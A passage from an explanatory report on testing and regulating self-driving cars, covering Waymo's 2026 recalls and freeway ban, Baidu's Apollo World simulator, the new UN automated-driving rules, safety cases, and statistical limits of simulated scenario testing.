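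These could be two separate groups of three cars, or the same three with a wrong date in one account. The date matters because entries on November 9, unlike entries on November 5, would mean that the update failed to stop the problem. The filing places the last three after the update, so its order of events is the better guide.

On November 6, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways starting November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department as saying that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May events.

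Waymo then stopped driverless freeway driving across the country. It had been using freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

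To have the ban lifted, Waymo must give the DMV enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The requirement covers detection and response separately, which fits that year's failures.

### Cars that stopped and then drove on

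In several of these cases, including the flood and the collision behind the police-signal recall, the car detected the hazard and began to respond correctly, but then drove on. Before that collision, the Waymo car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

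A December 2025 recall concerned the same kind of failure with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a bus with flashing red lights and then set off again before the lights went out. Waymo had already installed new software, but NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because cars were still passing stopped buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the fix.

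A short test can miss this kind of failure. If the simulation ends once the car has braked, the car passes, even if it would have set off again five seconds later. To test whether the car remembers a hand signal in the police case, the scenario needs a passing lorry to hide the officer briefly after the signal. If the officer stays in view, the scenario only tests whether the car can read the signal.

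Searches for crashes could also miss most of the 2026 failures. Adaptive stress testing, STRIVE and CAT all reward scenarios in which vehicles collide or come close to each other. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane events, so such a search might have missed them unless engineers had also defined driving in a closed lane as a failure. Engineers could add that definition fairly easily, since the simulator stores which lanes are closed.

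### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's main reply to criticism is that its cars crash much less often than human drivers do. It told reporters in November that the recalls were standard steps in improving the software, and that its data showed the cars were making roads safer. Rivers mentions Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) compares Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. Its Waymo data come from the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or death were 85% less frequent for Waymo than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%), and crashes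 between vehicles at intersections that caused any injury were 96% less frequent. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo.

Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, and people report minor crashes less consistently than Waymo does, so any comparison needs adjustments that experts can disagree about. But the reductions are too large for small adjustments to remove. For the 2026 recalls, it matters more that the data end in January 2025, before Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025. The study therefore provides hardly any evidence about freeway construction zones.

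Waymo's cars can have a low crash rate and still have the failures that led to the recalls. A few dozen dangerous events hardly change a crash rate averaged over hundreds of millions of miles. A car can be much safer than a human driver at intersections but worse at interpreting a row of cones. The average shows whether the service prevents injuries overall, but a road worker behind those cones has good reason to care about that particular failure.

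The lack of collisions when Waymo cars entered closed lanes is also weak evidence that such entries are harmless. If one entry in ten led to a collision, there would still be about a 31% chance of seeing none in 11 entries. Several entries may also have happened at the same place within a short time, which would make the evidence even weaker. In a more serious case in January, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and both NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating.

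### Which scenarios had Waymo tested?

Outsiders don't know which scenarios Waymo had simulated before any of these failures, so the recalls alone don't prove that its simulation is useless. Faults that Waymo found in simulation and fixed before release never appear in an NHTSA filing, so the public record contains only the ones it missed or decided to accept.

The failure in the flood has at least four possible explanations, each with a different remedy. If Waymo never simulated floodwater on a fast road, it needs better scenarios. If it did, and the simulated car stopped when the real one didn't, it needs a better simulator. If the simulated car drove through the water and passed because the test looked only for collisions, Waymo needs a better definition of failure. If engineers saw the failure and judged it too rare to delay the service, the remedy is a different decision about risk.

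Waymo could narrow down these explanations by running the April software in a reconstruction of the San Antonio road. If the simulated car drove into the water, the simulator was good enough and the scenario or the pass criterion was missing. If it stopped, the simulator was wrong in a way that mattered. The same test would work for the construction zones, where Waymo has at least 24 recorded entries to compare. Regulators would learn more from such a test than from another video of a rare scene, but Waymo's 2026 filings on floods and construction zones contain no simulation results.

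### Baidu's Apollo World

The Chinese company Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, announced a similar simulator, Apollo World, on November 3, 2026. *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026) reports that it generates camera and lidar data and that its simulated cars and pedestrians react to the vehicle being tested. Baidu already uses Apollo World to test Apollo Go's software.

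Baidu emphasises complete trips instead of single manoeuvres. This could help with failures like those in Phoenix, where the mistake began at the closed ramp. A test that started with the car already on the freeway would have missed it. Complete trips also leave time for a car to stop and then wrongly set off again. But a generated world has more time to drift in a longer simulation, and Baidu has not shown how well Apollo World stays consistent over a whole trip.

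Baidu trained Apollo World on more than a billion frames, and Apollo Go has driven 240 million km without a human driver. These figures measure the project's size, not its accuracy. They don't show that a failure in Apollo World would also happen on the road, or that software that passes there is safe. Lucia reports no failure rates and no comparison with real drives.

Baidu also says that each new version of its software needs more than 700,000 km of road testing on average, which Apollo World should help to reduce. By the rule of three, 700,000 km without a crash would show only that the crash rate is probably below one per 230,000 km. Showing with the same confidence that the software matches the American rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km would take 2.4 million km without a crash. Baidu could still use road tests that are too short to establish a low crash rate to check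 the simulator. It could record where Apollo World predicts that the new version will fail before each test, then publish how many of the actual failures the simulator had predicted.

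## What a simulated test may prove in a safety case

A regulator deciding whether to let a car drive itself must judge how strong the developer's simulations are as evidence. The first worldwide rules on this come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body where governments agree on technical standards for vehicles. These rules accept simulation only as part of a larger argument.

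### The UN rules at the end of 2026

The forum adopted the rules on June 24, 2026 in two versions, because its members belong to two overlapping treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, which recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the 1998 agreement provides no mutual recognition, and each country decides how to put the GTR into its own law.

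Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation will then take effect unless more than a fifth of them, or at least 13 countries, have objected. The June vote was unanimous, so the regulation will very probably take effect at the end of January 2027.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) outlines what the two texts demand. The car must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver, and the manufacturer must:

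- run a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks, which the authorities audit
- test the car in simulation, on a track and on public roads
- submit a safety case
- monitor the cars in service and report dangerous events

The texts contain few fixed pass marks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, objected that the draft defined neither the human driver used for comparison nor how much testing is "sufficient". The complaint is fair, since two examiners could disagree about the same file. But if the tests were fixed, developers could tune their software to them.

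The rules call for simulation, track and road tests, so simulation can replace individual track or road tests but not all tests of either kind. Proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs also allows examiners to use simulation for their own checks, including tests outside the operational design domain, if the simulator is capable of running them. For example, an examiner could simulate floodwater to check that a car not approved to drive through it stops.

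### A safety case for a pedestrian behind a van

A safety case consists of a claim about safety, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. Engineers often draw it as a tree in which each claim branches into smaller ones until evidence can support them directly. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) draws such a tree for SimLingo, a driving model that also takes instructions in words. One branch contains the argument that SimLingo rejects instructions it shouldn't follow.

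Suppose a developer claims that on dry streets with a 30 km/h limit, in daylight, its car avoids any pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van whom a competent and careful driver would avoid, and that the remaining collisions are acceptably rare. The argument is that this holds if five smaller claims hold:

| Claim | Evidence | Contribution of generated scenarios | Assumption they leave untested |
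|---|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the ways this happens on these streets | Crash reports, recordings, generated variations | Many combinations of speed, distance and walking pace | Nothing outside the list matters, such as a child on a scooter |
| The car detects the pedestrian and starts braking within 0.3 seconds | Track runs with a dummy, real and generated sensor data | More kinds of clothing, light and background | Real people are no harder to detect than generated ones |
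| The car slows near the van when it should, and responds safely once it sees the pedestrian | Closed-loop simulation, some track runs | Most of the evidence | Real pedestrians stop, run and turn back as simulated ones do |
| The car brakes at 7 m/s² | Brake tests on a track | None, since the simulator takes this figure as given | Cars in service brake as well as the test car |
| The remaining collisions are acceptably rare | Crash statistics, road recordings, monitoring | None, unless the tester weights each scenario by its real frequency | The traffic model has the right frequencies |

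Generated scenarios support the third claim best, but only if the test starts early enough. A careful driver may slow down on seeing a van outside a school. If every simulation begins with the car already beside the van at 30 km/h, the test leaves out the decision to slow down.

The table also assumes that engineers can examine detection and response separately, which is harder when one neural network turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised this problem in October 2026, saying that such a network's decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce. A developer can still measure when the car starts to brake, but can't tell from a late reaction whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or misjudged the danger.

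### Proof that the simulator is credible

The UN rules require evidence that the simulator itself is trustworthy. The Alliance complains that the draft even covered the qualifications of individual staff who work with the simulation tools. A June 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each toolchain, meaning the linked programs that simulate the road, the sensors and the car.

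Linked programs are difficult to assess because small errors can add up. Suppose the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of the car, which is travelling at 30 km/h, or v = 8.3 metres per second. With a delay t before braking and a deceleration a, the stopping distance is

v × t + v² / (2a)

| Delay | Deceleration | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s (simulated) | 7 m/s² (simulated) | 7.5 m | Stops |
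| 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | 9.1 m | Stops |
| 0.3 s | 5 m/s² | 9.4 m | Stops |
| 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 11.1 m | Hits the pedestrian |

The simulated test result is still correct if the real car differs from the simulated one only in reacting more slowly or only in having weaker brakes. When both differences are present, a car that would hit someone in reality passes the test. An examiner who checked the sensor model and the brake model separately, allowing each the error shown here, would approve both models.

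*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) finds that five frameworks for judging simulators, including the EU's, suit a single model better than several connected ones. It also describes the EU rules as general and qualitative. These rules may therefore not be detailed enough, although the Alliance finds the UN requirements too detailed.

Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend evaluating a simulator separately for each claim it has to support. For the van, this means staging some of the simulated near-misses on a track, as the GoMentum team did with its hesitating pedestrian. A simulator that passes this check can be trusted for dry streets at 30 km/h, but would need another check for wet ones.

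### Approval in Europe, self-certification in the United States

The EU already takes a similar approach. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, and covers simulation tools, safety management and in-service reporting. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN regulation to its approval system.

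In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator NHTSA investigates defects once the vehicles are on the road. As of May 2026, no federal safety standard specifically covered automated driving. In Waymo's 2026 recalls, for example, the fault appeared on the road before NHTSA learned of it. The US voted for GTR No. 26, but NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country that can't adopt such a text need only explain why in writing. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and may include chapters on safety cases and work zones. It is taking comments until July 31, 2027.

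Consumer Reports (2026) warned NHTSA that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance argues that rules on safety cases regulate a company's internal processes rather than the safety of its vehicles, and that outside review doesn't make the judgements less subjective. Consumer Reports has the better argument where much of the evidence comes from generated scenarios. The developer chooses the generator, the simulator and the definition of failure, and a mistake in any of them can let a car pass when it should fail. An outsider who chose even a few of the tests could catch some of these mistakes.

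### Known and unknown dangers

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise although nothing has broken, as when a working camera sees a pedestrian and the software takes the shape for part of the van. It sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult steps out 15 metres ahead, and the car stops in tests | A child runs out 8 metres ahead, and the car stops too late in tests |
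| Unknown | Nobody has tested a pedestrian with an umbrella, but the car would stop | Nobody has tested a pedestrian carrying a large mirror, and the car would not stop |

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, explain that engineers test for known and unknown dangers differently. For known dangers, they look for the boundary between conditions where the car fails and conditions where it copes. For unknown ones, they have to explore. The paper's system explores with a language model on a laptop, which writes scenarios that a second model criticises and a simulator runs. The system then either varies the scenarios that caused trouble or tries something new. Afterwards it groups the failures to find their triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a weakness, so that engineers can trace each one in the safety case.

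Each failure found this way moves from the unknown group to the known one, where engineers can fix it or keep the car away from it. But they can't tell from the number found how many are left, because nobody knows how many there were at the start.

Coverage scores can make testing look more complete than it is. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested situations that included a child running out between vehicles. They divided the car's speed into 7 steps, the pedestrian's or cyclist's speed into 5, the angle of approach into 8, the distance into 9 and the time of appearance into 6. After more than 1,000 runs, every step of every variable had come up at least once, which they report as 100% coverage. But there are 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations, and 1,000 runs can include at most 7% of them. Nine well-chosen runs would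 be enough for the same score, because no variable has more than nine steps. They also report a more useful measure, which is that the runs included 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical. Neither measure covers a variable that isn't on the list, such as a wet road.

Under the UN approach, the audit should reveal such omissions. A diagram in the French transport ministry's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (DGITM, 2023) places the assessment of scenario completeness in the audit.

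ISO 34502, published in 2022, sets out a process for scenario-based testing and sorts dangers by whether they disturb the car's perception, the surrounding traffic or the control of the vehicle. For a car approaching a parked van, these could be a pedestrian hidden behind the van, a cyclist swerving around it, and wet leaves under the car's tyres. Engineers who work through all three groups are less likely to vary only speeds and distances. The standard also concentrates on crashes that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Requiring a crash to be preventable keeps the focus on tests the car could pass, just as requiring a maze to be solvable does in reinforcement learning.

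UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, concerns the safety case itself. It lists topics the case has to address and calls for independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service that can show a claim is false. In the van example, the developer could record how long each car takes to start braking after a pedestrian comes into view. If the delay often exceeded 0.3 seconds, the second claim in the table would fail, even if nobody had been hit. Neither standard specifies how many simulated tests are enough.

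### The case for generated scenarios

A simulator can test how a car responds to a child running in front of it, which would be irresponsible to stage with a real child and worse to wait for in traffic. It can also vary the car's speed and distance systematically. Testing every combination of whole-number speeds from 20 to 50 km/h and whole-number distances from 5 to 45 metres takes 1,271 runs, enough to map when the car stops in time. At GoMentum, where each run took at least 10 minutes, the same tests would require more than 200 hours of track time.

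Developers can rerun the same tests after every software change. If a car that used to stop for a simulated pedestrian now hits them, the change is the likely cause, as long as the simulator gives repeatable results.

Generated scenarios, like adaptive stress testing, are better at refuting a claim than proving one. Ten thousand successful runs support the claim about the van only for situations that the generator can produce and the simulator can represent.

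### Many surprises, each very rare

Philip Koopman, an engineer who led the writing of UL 4600, raised a more basic objection in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). Dangerous surprises may have a heavy tail, meaning that much of the danger comes from very many kinds of surprise, each extremely rare. Developers hope that few surprises will remain if they keep finding and fixing them, but with a heavy tail, fixing the ones that have turned up would hardly lower the total danger.

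Suppose two cars each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles. The first faces 20 kinds of surprise and the second 50,000, with every kind equally common for a given car. Each car's developer drives 100 million miles and then fixes every kind that occurred. The chance that a particular kind never occurred is e^(−m), where m is the average number of times it comes up in that distance:

| | Few common surprises | Many rare surprises |
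|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 20 | 50,000 |
| Each kind occurs once per | 20 million miles | 50 billion miles |
| Average occurrences of each kind, m | 5 | 0.002 |
| Kinds found and fixed | about 20 | about 100 |
| Share of the danger that remains | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| New surprise rate | one per 150 million miles | still about one per million miles |

The second developer fixes five times as many faults as the first but gains almost no safety, so a long list of fixed faults is poor evidence of safety on its own.

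Generated scenarios help less than one might hope. If a simulator could produce surprises a hundred times as fast, in the same proportions as they occur on the road, the second developer would find about 9,000 kinds of surprise, and fixing them all would still leave 82% of the danger. Real generators also miss some kinds altogether, because nobody included the relevant object or behaviour.

The calculation assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise, which is too pessimistic for some repairs. A car that slows down whenever it can't interpret what is ahead may cope with thousands of kinds of surprise that nobody has listed. In CoinRun, agents that trained on more levels also did better on levels they had never seen. Developers can test how well a repair works on other kinds of failure by holding back some of the kinds they generate until after the repair. But this tests the repair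 only on failures that the generator can produce.

### Living with the surprises that remain

A developer can narrow the operational design domain to avoid some surprises without having to find them. If a third of the 50,000 kinds occur only at night, a service that runs only by day avoids that third. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways works in the same way. Narrowing the domain makes the service less useful, and the car still has to detect when it is about to leave its permitted conditions.

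Problems that testing misses will turn up in service, so regulators want to hear about them quickly. AAMVA, the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, supports safety cases in its *Comments on Proposed UN Global Technical Regulation for Automated Driving Systems* but says that robust monitoring must accompany them. Consumer Reports wants companies to report how far their cars drive as well as how often they crash, since the number of crashes means little without the mileage. Monitoring can limit how often an unexpected problem recurs, but passengers and bystanders are still at risk the first time it happens.

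Near-misses can give earlier warning. In October 2026, the European Commission told the UN working group about a study of recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Ranking drives by the distance to the vehicle ahead would place a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883). Most warnings could still be false alarms, because normal drives are so much more common than crashes.

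Developers can also estimate how much of the danger is still unknown from how often surprises repeat. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method from the 1950s, gives

chance that the next surprise is a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all surprises seen

Both developers in the example see about 100 surprises. The first sees nearly every kind several times, so the estimate is about 1%. The second sees almost every kind only once, so the estimate is close to 100%, which is correct because nearly all the danger remains. The estimate works only if the developer keeps counting a kind of surprise when it recurs after the repair, even if the car now handles it. Otherwise, every kind will appear to have occurred only once.

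The estimate also depends on which surprises count as the same kind. SafePlanner reduced 520 hazardous behaviours to 15 root causes, and counting behaviours could give a very different estimate from counting causes. The surprises also have to come from ordinary driving. If they come from a generator, the formula estimates the chance that the generator will produce something new, which can fall to zero while thousands of surprises that the generator can't produce could still happen on the road.
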